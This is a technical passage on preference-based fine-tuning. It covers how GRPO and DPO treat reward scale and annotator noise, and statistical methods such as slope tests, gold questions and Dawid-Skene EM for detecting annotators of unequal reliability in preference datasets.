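Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning models, removes the scale during training. For each prompt, the current policy generates a group of G responses with rewards R₁, …, R_G. The algorithm gives each response an advantage,

Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean(R) ) / std(R)

and the update raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. If the learned reward is a(x)·r, both the numerator and the denominator contain a(x), and it cancels. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note this invariance to shifting and rescaling the rewards.

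But the division also cancels the true stakes. Let s(x) be the standard deviation of the true reward on prompt x. The learned reward has standard deviation a(x)·s(x), and the division removes both factors. With two responses per group, the advantages keep only the sign of the reward difference, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 10.

With very large groups, as Vojnovic and Yun show, the reward term becomes the expected reward divided by its standard deviation under the current policy. Applying their analysis to the two-response example, with an even reference model, gives the probability at which training settles:

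p = ½ · ( 1 + 1/√(1 + λ²) )

Neither a(x) nor the true gap appears in it. At λ = 0.5 the better response gets 95% on both prompts, as it would for any other positive gap. This figure is not directly comparable with the 88% above, because GRPO's penalty behaves at convergence like a KL divergence with the policy and the reference model exchanged. Vojnovic and Yun find that dropping the division and using the ordinary KL penalty recovers the RLHF objective, and therefore the effective coefficient λ/a(x).

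Several recent methods drop the division, for reasons unrelated to annotators. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning problems where an automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. When nearly all answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives the question extra weight. They called this a question-level difficulty bias and removed the division in a variant named Dr. GRPO.

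Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update equals the group's standard deviation times a term that contrasts the right and wrong answers. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its update equals the square of the standard deviation times the same term. In large groups, a question that the model answers correctly 5% of the time therefore gets 44% of the weight of one it answers correctly half the time under GRPO, but only 19% under Dr. GRPO. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of gradient weight on extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

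The evidence on whether to keep the division is mixed:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing it raised a score for how faithfully a model expresses its uncertainty by 0.06 on average.
- *GDPO* (2026) reports the opposite danger in a tool-calling task with separate rewards for correctness and format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time, but without the division it never did, though its accuracy was almost the same.
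- *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as an adaptive step size that adjusts the update to each prompt.

None of these results shows whether to divide when the reward is learned from unequal annotators. An automatic checker uses the same scale for every question, so there is no a(x) to remove, and the division can only distort the weights. With a learned reward, whether dividing is better depends on whether the annotators' slopes or the true stakes vary more across prompts. In the earlier example of the minor coding flaw and the serious medical error, the true gaps were in a ratio of 1 to 5 and the learned gaps in a ratio of 2 to 1. Dividing would treat both prompts equally, which is still wrong but closer to the true ratio than the learned reward is.

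A common compromise subtracts each prompt's mean reward and divides by a standard deviation computed over many prompts. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) uses this scheme for RLHF with learned reward models and a KL penalty. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) divides by one running estimate so that questions far from their target get larger updates, though its results differed from those with GRPO's scaling by no more than the variation between random seeds. Dividing by a shared number removes a common factor, as Ziegler and colleagues' rescaling of the reward model does, and leaves the ratio between the coding prompt and the medical prompt at ten.

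Some recipes also omit the KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which covers training on science and mathematics problems, subtracts the group mean without dividing, and it has no KL term because two copies of the model did not fit in memory. If a developer used such a recipe with a learned reward, a(x) would have no λ to distort but would still determine how fast training proceeds on each prompt. When training stopped, the policy would have moved furthest on the prompts with the most reliable labels.

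### The same distortion in DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has no separate reward to normalize, so the slope enters through the DPO coefficient β. For an annotator with noise temperature τ, the correct value is β = λ/τ, where λ is the KL coefficient. The labels determine only this ratio, so a developer who wants a particular KL coefficient must get τ from another source.

Pooled labels have no single τ. Let m be the margin between responses A and B, meaning the log ratio log(π/π_ref) of A minus that of B. If a share P̄ of the labels favors A, the expected DPO loss on the pair is

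− P̄ log σ(βm) − (1 − P̄) log σ(−βm)

Its derivative with respect to m is −β[ P̄ − σ(βm) ], which is zero when σ(βm) equals P̄. The optimal margin is therefore the pooled log odds divided by β:

m* = L(Δ)/β

This holds when the policy is flexible enough to match every pair and the cycle sums are zero. The optimal policy for the true reward has a margin of Δ/λ, so the coefficient β that would produce it is λL(Δ)/Δ. For an equal mix of the careful and the careless annotator, β would have to be 0.92λ for a gap of 1, 0.66λ for a gap of 2, and 0.30λ for a gap of 8, so no single value is right for all three gaps.

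If different annotators label different prompts, the optimal margin on prompt x is a(x)Δ/β, so the effective KL coefficient is β/a(x). With β = 0.5, the margin is 4 on the coding prompts and 0.4 on the medical prompts, the same log odds as with a separate reward model. Skipping the reward model leaves the distortion unchanged, but developers can no longer inspect or rescale the reward before training the policy.

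### Why β is a poor correction for noise

Even when all annotators share one τ, changing β may not have the effect that the formula predicts. Kruzhilov points out that β also multiplies the gradient. The derivative of the DPO loss −log σ(βm) with respect to the margin is

− β σ(−βm)

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so m = 0 and the size of the derivative is β/2. Halving β therefore halves the first update. A smaller β should let the policy move further from the reference model, but it also makes the policy move more slowly.

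Kruzhilov measured the combined effect by training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent with the same learning rate and differed only in β. The results are averages over several random seeds, except at β = 0.3, which had only one run.

| β | KL per token | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
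| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

If training reached the optimum, the KL would keep rising as β falls. Instead it peaks between 0.0025 and 0.003 and then drops almost to zero. Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple stopping rule. Suppose that training on a pair effectively ends when the derivative falls below a small tolerance ε. Solving βσ(−βm) = ε for the margin gives

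m = (1/β) · log( β/ε − 1 )

When β is below 2ε, the derivative is under the tolerance ε from the start, so the policy barely moves. The margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6ε and falls as β increases further. The observed peak implies a tolerance of about 0.0006, and with that value the formula reproduces the general shape of the sweep.

If a developer discovers that the annotators are twice as noisy as assumed, the correct response is to halve β, which should double the margins that a given set of labels produces. In this sweep, lowering β from 0.02 to 0.01 raised the mean margin by only 65%, and lowering it from 0.002 to 0.001 cut the mean margin by more than three quarters. The same correction can therefore help or harm depending on the learning rate and the length of training, which have nothing to do with the annotators.

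The validation loss does not show how large the KL is. The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin m, so a run with half the β and twice the margin has the same loss. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences labeled by AI, Kruzhilov compared a run at β = 0.01 with one at β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. After the first epoch their validation losses never differed by more than 0.005, but the KL of the first was about three to four times that of the second. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare answers, differed by about 14 percentage points. In a similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3, the KL differed tenfold.

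These experiments used small models, and the sweep used an optimizer that makes the effect easy to see. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. This cancels the extra factor of β unless β is very small, and the problem often goes unnoticed at common values between 0.01 and 0.2. Retuning the learning rate for each β also compensates for much of it. Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β, which removes the extra factor from the gradient without changing the optimum.

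With any of these repairs, a single β can correct for a noise level shared by all the labels, but correcting for unequal annotators requires a coefficient that varies by label. Some methods for prompt-dependent noise provide such a coefficient.

### Noise and the KL budget

Correct scaling does not make noisy labels as good as clean ones. Aouad and colleagues ask how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons if its average KL from the reference model may not exceed K. In their model, the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that

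gain ≤ s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Two separate limits produce the minimum. A policy that stays within K nats of the reference model can't raise the average reward by more than s√(2K), even with exact rewards. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the policy can't do better than the best of those. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the second limit is 8.7 nats. A developer who sets K = 2 is well below that and can gain at most 2s.

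This bound is the same for perfect and noisy labels, but noise affects how close a policy can get to it. For noisy labels, Aouad and colleagues guarantee a gain of the same form, with a constant that depends on the noise temperature τ relative to s. In one case from their proof, the policy draws two random responses and returns the one that a single label favors. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.69 nats, whatever the quality of the label. The average gain is 0.56s if the label is always right, 0.36s at τ = s, and 0.22s at τ = 2s.

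More comparisons can recover this loss. If annotators compare each response with many others, the fraction it wins becomes a reliable score even though individual labels are noisy. Aouad and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring response comes arbitrarily close to the best one as the numbers of responses and comparisons grow.

Their experiments agree with the predicted growth. They took true rewards from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, trained much smaller reward models on its labels, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. In the noisy condition, Bradley-Terry sampling changed 33.6% of the labels. The highest true reward that best-of-n selection reached still grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest reward model, this form explained 95% of the variation, compared with 99% with clean labels, and growth in proportion to log M fitted the noisy results equally well. The simulated annotator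 had the same temperature throughout, so the experiments measure the harm from noise but not from differences in noise between annotators.

Unequal noise adds a loss that more labels do not remove. Suppose the rewards on every prompt are normal under the reference model with the same standard deviation s, and the reward model has learned a(x)·r exactly. The closed-form policy then spends a(x)²s²/(2λ²) nats on prompt x and gains a(x)s²/λ in true reward. Spreading the same total KL evenly over the prompts would give the largest possible average gain. The distorted policy achieves only a fraction of it:

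mean(a) / √( mean(a²) )

For equal numbers of prompts with a = 2 and a = 0.2, the fraction is 77%. If the careful annotator instead supplies 80% of the labels on coding prompts and 20% on medical ones, the factors for small gaps are 1.64 and 0.56, and the fraction rises to 90%. Changing λ doesn't change the fraction, because λ affects the policy's total KL but not the share on each prompt.

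## Checking a dataset for unequal annotators

Anyone with a preference dataset can check whether its annotators are unequally reliable before training. The available checks depend on what the dataset records.

### The fields to look for

The usual record of a prompt, two responses and a label is too little to compare annotators. Four more things help:

- stable annotator identities, which link all the labels from one person or AI judge;
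- overlap, so that several annotators label the same comparisons;
- repeated items, which the same annotator labels twice;
- response times, which can help to tell a close pair from one that is hard to judge.

MultiPref comes closest to having everything this check needs. It lacks only repeated items, and its annotators supplied about 184 labels each on average. PRISM identifies its participants, but no item was labeled by more than one of them. A separate release of HelpSteer2 includes the individual scores behind its aggregated ones, but not who gave them. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* on only MultiPref and HelpSteer2, because very few public datasets have several labels per item.

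A project has to plan repeated items while it is still collecting labels, but response times may already exist. Xing notes that annotation platforms typically record them and could release them.

### Why agreement is not enough

The obvious first statistic is how often two annotators agree. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are independent, the agreement rate is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

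The agreement rate between two annotators can't show whether they are equally accurate, because it depends only on the product of the amounts by which their accuracies exceed 50%. Two annotators who are each 75% accurate agree on 62.5% of comparisons, and so do a perfect annotator and one who is 62.5% accurate. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an agreement rate of 73% for general instruction tasks, which would fit two annotators who are each 84% accurate, or a perfect one and one who is 73% accurate. Adding a third annotator on the same comparisons can distinguish these cases, because the three pairwise agreement rates are enough to determine all three accuracies.

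Agreement also depends on which pairs an annotator receives, since a careful annotator with close pairs can look like a careless one with easy pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) explains that raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha, a version that corrects for chance, are poor guides here because they count a reversed label the same whether the pair is close or easy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a label changes its log likelihood by exactly the gap between the two responses' scores. With a gap of 0.2, the better response is only 1.2 times as likely to win as the worse one, so a reversal means little. With a gap of 4, it is 55 times as likely to win, so a reversal is strong evidence of an error.

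The accuracy of a trained reward model is also a poor warning sign. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The flips mostly moved the predicted probabilities toward 50% without changing which response scored higher. This fits the ceiling on pooled log odds, which is 0.85 at a flip rate of 30%. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error (the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) fell from 0.183 to 0.086, so a reward model can be well calibrated even when its training labels are very noisy.

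### Repeated comparisons

If the dataset contains repeats, the simplest test of an individual is how often they give the same label twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* analyzes this test with a model in which the annotator pays attention to a comparison with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The two labels match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ/2 is the probability that an attentive annotator gives two different labels. The test needs neither an expert nor a correct answer, and it doesn't penalize unusual tastes.

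It works well when δ is small, which is doubtful for close pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the careful annotator from earlier, with a slope of 2, repeats their label 96% of the time at a gap of 2 but only 61% of the time at a gap of 0.5. An annotator who receives many close pairs will therefore look like they are guessing.

High consistency can also mislead. A person who always picks the longer response never contradicts themselves, nor does one who always picks the first response if the order stays the same on the second showing. Some people remember their first answer. For AI judges, the test can be uninformative. Xu and colleagues ran theirs with random sampling turned off, so a judge should give the same answer every time.

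Averaging within each annotator before summarizing consistency over a whole dataset keeps the most prolific annotators from dominating the result. Ghafouri and colleagues did this in a related calculation, and it changed their figures by less than one point per category.

### Experts and gold questions

Another way to test an individual is to compare their labels with an expert's. Let p be the probability that an attentive annotator prefers response A, and pₑ the probability that the expert does. In the same model of attention, the average agreement rate is

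1/2 + c̄η/2

where c̄ is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2). It equals 1 if everyone is certain and of the same mind, and it is near 0 if most pairs are close. The number of agreements follows a binomial distribution, so when c̄ is known the best test based on agreement is a simple pass mark.

Suppose a project wants to distinguish annotators who pay attention 80% of the time from those who do so 95% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. A normal approximation gives the number of labels that the expert must check for each annotator:

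| c̄ | Agreement at 80% attention | Agreement at 95% attention | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97.5% | about 100 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 92.8% | about 220 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 73.8% | about 1,550 |

*How Humans Help LLMs* derives a lower bound on the error of any such test, even one that uses the true preference probabilities. On PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback data, reducing this bound to a reasonable level takes 100 to 500 labels per annotator. On Skywork data, far fewer are enough because most of the preferences are clear. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert may have to redo several hundred of them, and the company might as well hire the expert to do the labeling.

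Gold questions reduce this cost by bringing c̄ close to 1. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, require that the answer be certain and that the question look like the ordinary ones. They suggest using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred, because annotators can more easily recognize and exploit a small set. They take as candidates the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and suggest that human experts then filter them. On most of the six datasets they examined, the Skywork reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

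Liu and colleagues then tried realistic gold questions on 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, and compared them with questions that gave an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. For each type, they divided annotators into those who answered every test question correctly and those who missed at least one, and compared the two groups' accuracy on ordinary questions. The gap in accuracy was larger when they divided annotators by the gold questions. An obvious instruction is a weaker test because people can follow it without reading the responses.

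Gold questions are useful for finding annotators who guess, but they are little help in comparing slopes. At a gap (Δ) of 5, an annotator with a slope (γ) of 1 is right 99.3% of the time, and one with a slope of 2 is almost always right. Either would make fewer than one error on average in a hundred such questions. In Xing's analysis, the information in one label about the slope is proportional to Δ²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct label. For a given annotator, this information is greatest when γΔ is about 2.4, which corresponds to being right 92% of the time. To compare slopes, a project should therefore add questions of medium difficulty whose answers experts have settled.

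Careful annotators can score low on gold questions. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, an annotator who answers every question correctly scores only 95%. Gold questions selected with a reward model trained on pooled labels may also reflect majority taste, and then people with different values fail them. Annotators who recognize the gold questions can score well by concentrating on those and hurrying through the rest.

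### A slope for each annotator

If every response has a reference score, an annotator's slope can be estimated by logistic regression of their labels on the difference between the two responses' scores. The regression should include an offset, because a habit of choosing the first response shifts the log odds by a fixed amount regardless of that difference. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of mental healthcare questions labeled by clinicians, uses an offset and a slope for each annotator, with regularization to keep the estimates stable.

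The cleanest measurement comes from a perceptual task in which the experimenters set the difference in quality between the two options, from −3 to 3. Xing reanalyzed 31,854 choices by 25 participants, who judged which of two bars was closer to a target orientation. The slopes fitted to individual participants ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, and the pooled slope was 1.14. At a difference of 1, the least sensitive participant would be right 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%.

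Chance can't explain a range this wide. Each participant made about 1,270 choices, so if the seven gap levels were equally common, the slopes' standard errors would be about 0.03 at the low end and 0.19 at the high end. The slopes combine attention, effort and eyesight, so they do not show why people differed. The task also doesn't involve preferences, so the range can't be used to estimate how much text annotators differ.

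For text, nobody sets the true gap, so the reference score has to come from a reward model or from other annotators. This creates two problems.

An annotator whose values differ from those behind the reference scores gets a low slope however consistent they are. Suppose the reference scores of three responses are A = 2, B = 0 and C = −2, but the annotator's own rewards are A = 0, B = 2 and C = −2. The annotator labels all three pairs equally often, with a slope of 1 on their own rewards. Regressing those labels on the reference gaps gives a slope of about 0.3.

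The other problem is circularity, since the reward model is trained on the labels it is used to check. If the careful annotator labeled all the coding prompts and the careless one all the medical prompts, the reward gaps it learns equal the log odds in each annotator's labels. Both annotators then have a slope of 1 against this model, and even a tenfold difference between them doesn't show up. A usable reference needs labels from outside the group under test, or at least annotators who work on the same prompts.

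### A test of equal slopes

Fitted slopes always differ somewhat by chance. To test whether they differ by more than that, one can fit the data twice, once with a common slope and once with a separate slope for each annotator, and compare the maximized log likelihoods:

Λ = 2( ℓ_separate − ℓ_common )

With K annotators, the second fit has K − 1 extra parameters, because one slope only sets the unit of reward. If the true slopes are equal and each annotator has many labels, Λ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. This approximation rests on a proof by Xu and colleagues that the estimates from their model for judges, which includes the common-slope model as a special case, become normally distributed as comparisons accumulate.

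If all 227 annotators in MultiPref had equal slopes, Λ would average 226 and exceed about 262 only 5% of the time. With this many degrees of freedom, the chi-square distribution is nearly normal. *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions* (2023) proves a similar normal limit for tests of many item scores in the Bradley-Terry model, but not for tests of annotator slopes.

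The test can detect a large difference in slope with few labels. If two annotators label pairs with a known gap of 1, about 30 labels from each give an 80% chance of distinguishing slopes of 2 and 0.2 at the 5% level. Distinguishing slopes of 1 and 1.3 with the same probability takes nearly 1,000 labels from each.

Real preference data make the test harder to use:

- Without overlap it can fail completely. If each annotator has their own prompts, the prompt scale factors can absorb the slopes, and Λ is zero.
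- If every comparison has its own unknown gap and only four labels, the number of unknowns grows with the dataset, and the chi-square approximation may be wrong. A safer method is to simulate labels from the common-slope fit, repeat both fits on each simulated dataset, and compare the observed Λ with the results.

A large Λ can have causes other than unequal slopes, such as differences in annotators' flip rates or values. The equal-slopes test can also miss real disagreement, as in an example from *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Three judges compare a correct but terse piece of code, a polished one with a fatal bug, and an incomplete one. The coding expert ranks the correct code first, but the two general-purpose judges prefer the polished one, and the pooled labels favor the correct code over the polished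 code only 31% of the time. A fit that allows only the slopes to differ gives all three judges nearly the same slope, so the test would find little difference between them.

*Is Complexity the Problem?*, a 2026 study of choice experiments, describes a direct test for reversals. The null hypothesis is that, in every pair, all participants prefer the same option and differ only in how strongly they prefer it. The test finds the pattern of shared preferences that gives the data the highest likelihood, then compares that fit with one that lets each participant's preferences vary freely. It strongly rejected the null hypothesis on the study's data. The test needs enough choices from each participant on each type of comparison to estimate that participant's preference rates, and few preference datasets have that many.

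### Reliability scores in two public datasets

When several annotators label the same items, an algorithm can estimate their error rates and infer the correct labels at the same time, without a reference score. Huang and colleagues did this for judgments of helpfulness in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Each label was a preference for one response, a preference for the other, or a tie. An annotator's reliability score is the probability of giving the correct label, averaged over these three cases, so random guessing scores 0.33.

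| Dataset | Source of the labels | Mean score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 227 identified annotators | 0.646 | mostly 0.5 to 0.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | six positions in the record | 0.617 | 0.479 to 0.699 |

Some MultiPref annotators scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that these were mainly people with very few labels. Someone with a true accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 15 percentage points after 10 labels and 3.5 points after 184. Part of the spread in the table is therefore sampling error. One could estimate how much by simulating equally reliable annotators with the same numbers of labels and running the same algorithm on them. Dropping everyone below a fixed score would mostly remove people with too few labels for a reliable estimate.

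The HelpSteer2 range compares six label positions rather than six people. The dataset doesn't identify annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label on every item as coming from one annotator, the second from another, and so on. If the order of labels were random, each position would contain a similar mix of people and the six scores would be nearly equal. But the scores differ, and so do the labels. Labels in the first three positions are higher and less variable, and those in the last position show the smallest differences between responses. The order therefore doesn't seem random, but it could reflect how the project sorted its records or which items received extra labels, as well as who supplied them. If many people share a position, its score also averages over them and can hide the best and worst individuals.

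### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

The last check doesn't require annotator identities. If a single reward explains the labels, the cycle sums are zero, apart from sampling error. Xing applied this check to 57,477 votes on 64 language models from Chatbot Arena, treating each model as one item with one score. Xing removed ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and then pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group that remained had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

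Xing converted each pair's votes to log odds, found the scores that fit them best by weighted least squares, and measured the share of the squared log odds that the scores did not explain. This cyclic share was 4.2%. Some of it comes from sampling error, since even votes generated by a Bradley-Terry model have nonzero cycle sums. To measure this, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model, simulated 2,000 sets of votes from it with the same number of votes per pair as the real data, and recalculated the share for each set. The simulated shares in this parametric bootstrap averaged 2.5%, and 95% of them were below 3.5%. Under the fitted model, the probability of a share at least as high as the observed one was 0.008.

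A likelihood-ratio test of the Bradley-Terry model gave nearly the same result, with a bootstrap probability of 0.007. But the departure from Bradley-Terry was small. Using one score per model lost about 0.0013 bits per vote, after a rough correction for sampling error. No single triangle of models stood out, given how many triangles Xing examined.

The result also depends on how one treats ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each model moves all the log odds toward zero and raises the probability to 0.06 on the same pairs. When Xing also included pairs with fewer votes, the excess was no longer significant. With ties removed, the excess remained significant at a minimum of 50 votes per pair (probability 0.046) and at a minimum of 200 (0.008).

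Unequal slopes could produce a cyclic share of this size. The equal mixture of the careful and careless annotators has a share of 2.6% on three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, before any sampling error. But the votes combine many users and many kinds of prompts. Groups of users with different tastes would also create cycles, and so would models that are strong on different topics, if some pairs of models were compared more often on one topic than on another.

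The cycle test is also much less sensitive than a test that uses annotator identities. In the three-response example, detecting the cycle with 80% probability takes about 470 labels per pair, even though the slopes differ tenfold. Chatbot Arena can collect that many because it compares the same models repeatedly. A reward-model dataset usually has only a handful of labels for each pair of responses, and often has no loops of comparisons to test.

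## Estimating error rates from overlapping labels

When several annotators label the same comparisons, their agreement can show how often each is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct labels. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene's (1979) *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which dealt with patient records. These contain many errors and often can't be checked against a true answer. In their data, five anaesthetists used a standard form to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, use the same data and note that one anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

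### The Dawid-Skene model

Suppose each comparison i has a hidden true label Tᵢ, either A or B. The true label is A in a share π_A of the comparisons and B in the remaining share π_B. Each annotator k has a confusion matrix Cₖ, whose entry Cₖ(t, y) is the probability that the annotator reports y when the true label is t. With two labels, the matrix has two free numbers, the annotator's accuracy when A is better and their accuracy when B is better.

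Given the true label, the model assumes that annotators make their errors independently. The log likelihood of all the labels is then

Σᵢ ln[ Σₜ πₜ Πₖ Cₖ(t, yᵢₖ) ]

where yᵢₖ is annotator k's label on comparison i, and the product runs over the annotators who labeled that comparison.

If A is the response the annotator saw first, the confusion matrix can describe a position bias. For example, an annotator might be right 95% of the time when the first response is better but only 65% of the time when the second is. Their vote for the first response multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.95/0.35, or 2.7. Their vote for the second multiplies its odds by 0.65/0.05, or 13, because they rarely choose it by mistake. A single accuracy of 80% would give both votes a factor of 4.

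Larger matrices need much more data. On the four-point scale, each anaesthetist's matrix has 12 free numbers. With five anaesthetists and three more numbers for the shares of patients in each category, the model has to estimate 63 numbers from only 315 ratings. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, warn that such estimates are likely to be very unstable except in very large samples.

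### The two steps of the EM algorithm

The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm estimates the annotators' error rates and the true labels together. It usually starts by treating the majority vote on each comparison as the true label and counting how often each annotator disagrees with it. It then uses these error rates in Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each true label, re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats the two calculations.

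The E-step uses the current error rates to calculate the probability that the true label of comparison i is t:

μᵢ(t) = πₜ Πₖ Cₖ(t, yᵢₖ) / Σₛ πₛ Πₖ Cₖ(s, yᵢₖ)

Suppose responses A and B are equally likely to be better. Whichever is better, Priya votes for it 90% of the time, and Sam and Tom each vote for it 60% of the time. Priya votes for A, while Sam and Tom vote for B. If A is better, these votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.144/0.180, or 0.8, so the model's estimate favors A even though the majority voted for B.

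On the log odds scale, a vote from someone with accuracy p has a weight of ln[p/(1 − p)]. Priya's vote weighs 2.20, and Sam's and Tom's weigh 0.41 each. It would take six people as accurate as Sam to outvote Priya. Using the accuracies themselves as weights would wrongly make B the winner, by 1.2 to 0.9.

The M-step recalculates the error rates by counting, with each comparison weighted by the probabilities from the E-step:

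Cₖ(t, y) = Σᵢ μᵢ(t) · 1[yᵢₖ = y] / Σᵢ μᵢ(t)

Both sums run over the comparisons that annotator k labeled, and 1[yᵢₖ = y] is 1 if the label was y and 0 otherwise. The new value of πₜ is the average of μᵢ(t) over all comparisons. If each annotator has a single accuracy, the new accuracy is the average probability that their labels were correct. In the comparison above, Priya's label counts as 0.8 of a correct answer, and Sam's and Tom's count as 0.2 each.

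The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. No round lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum instead of the best solution. Running it from several starting points reduces this risk.

Annotators with few labels cause another problem. Pullin and colleagues point out that EM often gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If an annotator's estimated accuracy is 100%, their vote has infinite weight and overrules everyone else's. A prior fixes this by acting like a few imaginary earlier labels. The default in Pullin and colleagues' software is equivalent to roughly eight labels at 60% accuracy. An annotator whose only three labels were certainly correct would then get an estimate of about 71% instead of 100%.

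Dawid-Skene's advantage over majority voting depends on the annotators. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the two methods on simulated annotators, with three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid-Skene recovered the true labels more often by six to seven percentage points when some annotators were adversarial, and by 3.0 to 3.5 points when none were. These conditions favored Dawid-Skene because the simulated annotators made errors independently and at fixed rates, as the model assumes.

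### Why agreement reveals accuracy

For an annotator with accuracy p, let u = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The earlier formula for the agreement rate q of two annotators with independent errors then becomes 2q − 1 = u₁u₂, and three annotators give three such equations for three unknowns. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, give the solution, which in this notation is

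u₁² = (2q₁₂ − 1)(2q₁₃ − 1) / (2q₂₃ − 1)

Suppose Priya agrees with each of Sam and Tom on 58% of comparisons, while Sam and Tom agree with each other on 52%. For Priya, u² is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so u is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. For Sam and for Tom, u² is 0.16 × 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.04, so u is 0.2 and their accuracy is 60%. Sam and Tom each agree with Priya more often than with each other because her labels are more often correct.

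Taking the positive square root assumes that annotators do better than chance. Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 60% and 60%, since reversing everyone's labels doesn't change who agrees with whom. Starting EM from the majority vote usually leads to the right solution if most annotators do better than chance.

The calculation is exact for the true agreement rates, but estimates from small samples can be very imprecise. By Joglekar and colleagues' variance formulas, Priya's estimated accuracy in this example has a standard error of about 16 percentage points after 1,000 shared comparisons, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 9,700. The error is large because the accuracy estimate's denominator depends on the 52% agreement between Sam and Tom, which is hard to distinguish from 50%. Three annotators who are each 80% accurate need only about 150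 shared comparisons for a 5-point standard error. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), which uses the same identity to combine automatic labeling rules, proves an error bound that grows as the fifth power of 1/u for the weakest source.

Real projects rarely have three annotators who label every task. Joglekar and colleagues extend their method to annotators who share only some of their tasks, as long as every pair in a group of three shares at least one. EM also handles incomplete overlap by using only the labels that exist.

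### When overlap is not enough

The rate at which two annotators agree can't determine how accurate each one is. With a full confusion matrix for each annotator, there are five unknowns, including the share of comparisons in which A is better, but the four possible combinations of labels provide only three independent numbers. With three annotators, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

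Walter and Irwig describe an exception, due to Hui and Walter, for two observers who examine two populations. It works if the true labels are distributed differently in the two populations but each observer's error rates are the same in both. A preference project could arrange this by showing the stronger of two language models first in one group of comparisons and second in the other. In effect, the rule "always pick the stronger model" would serve as a third annotator. Its errors would have to be independent of the human annotators' errors. They would not be if people were drawn to the stronger model's polished style even when its answer was wrong.

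Reward training data usually has only one label per comparison, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. If A and B are equally likely to be better, every label has probability 1/2 whatever the annotator's accuracy, so the likelihood is flat. EM still converges without an error. It starts from the majority vote, which is just the one label on each comparison, so it gives every annotator an accuracy of 100%.

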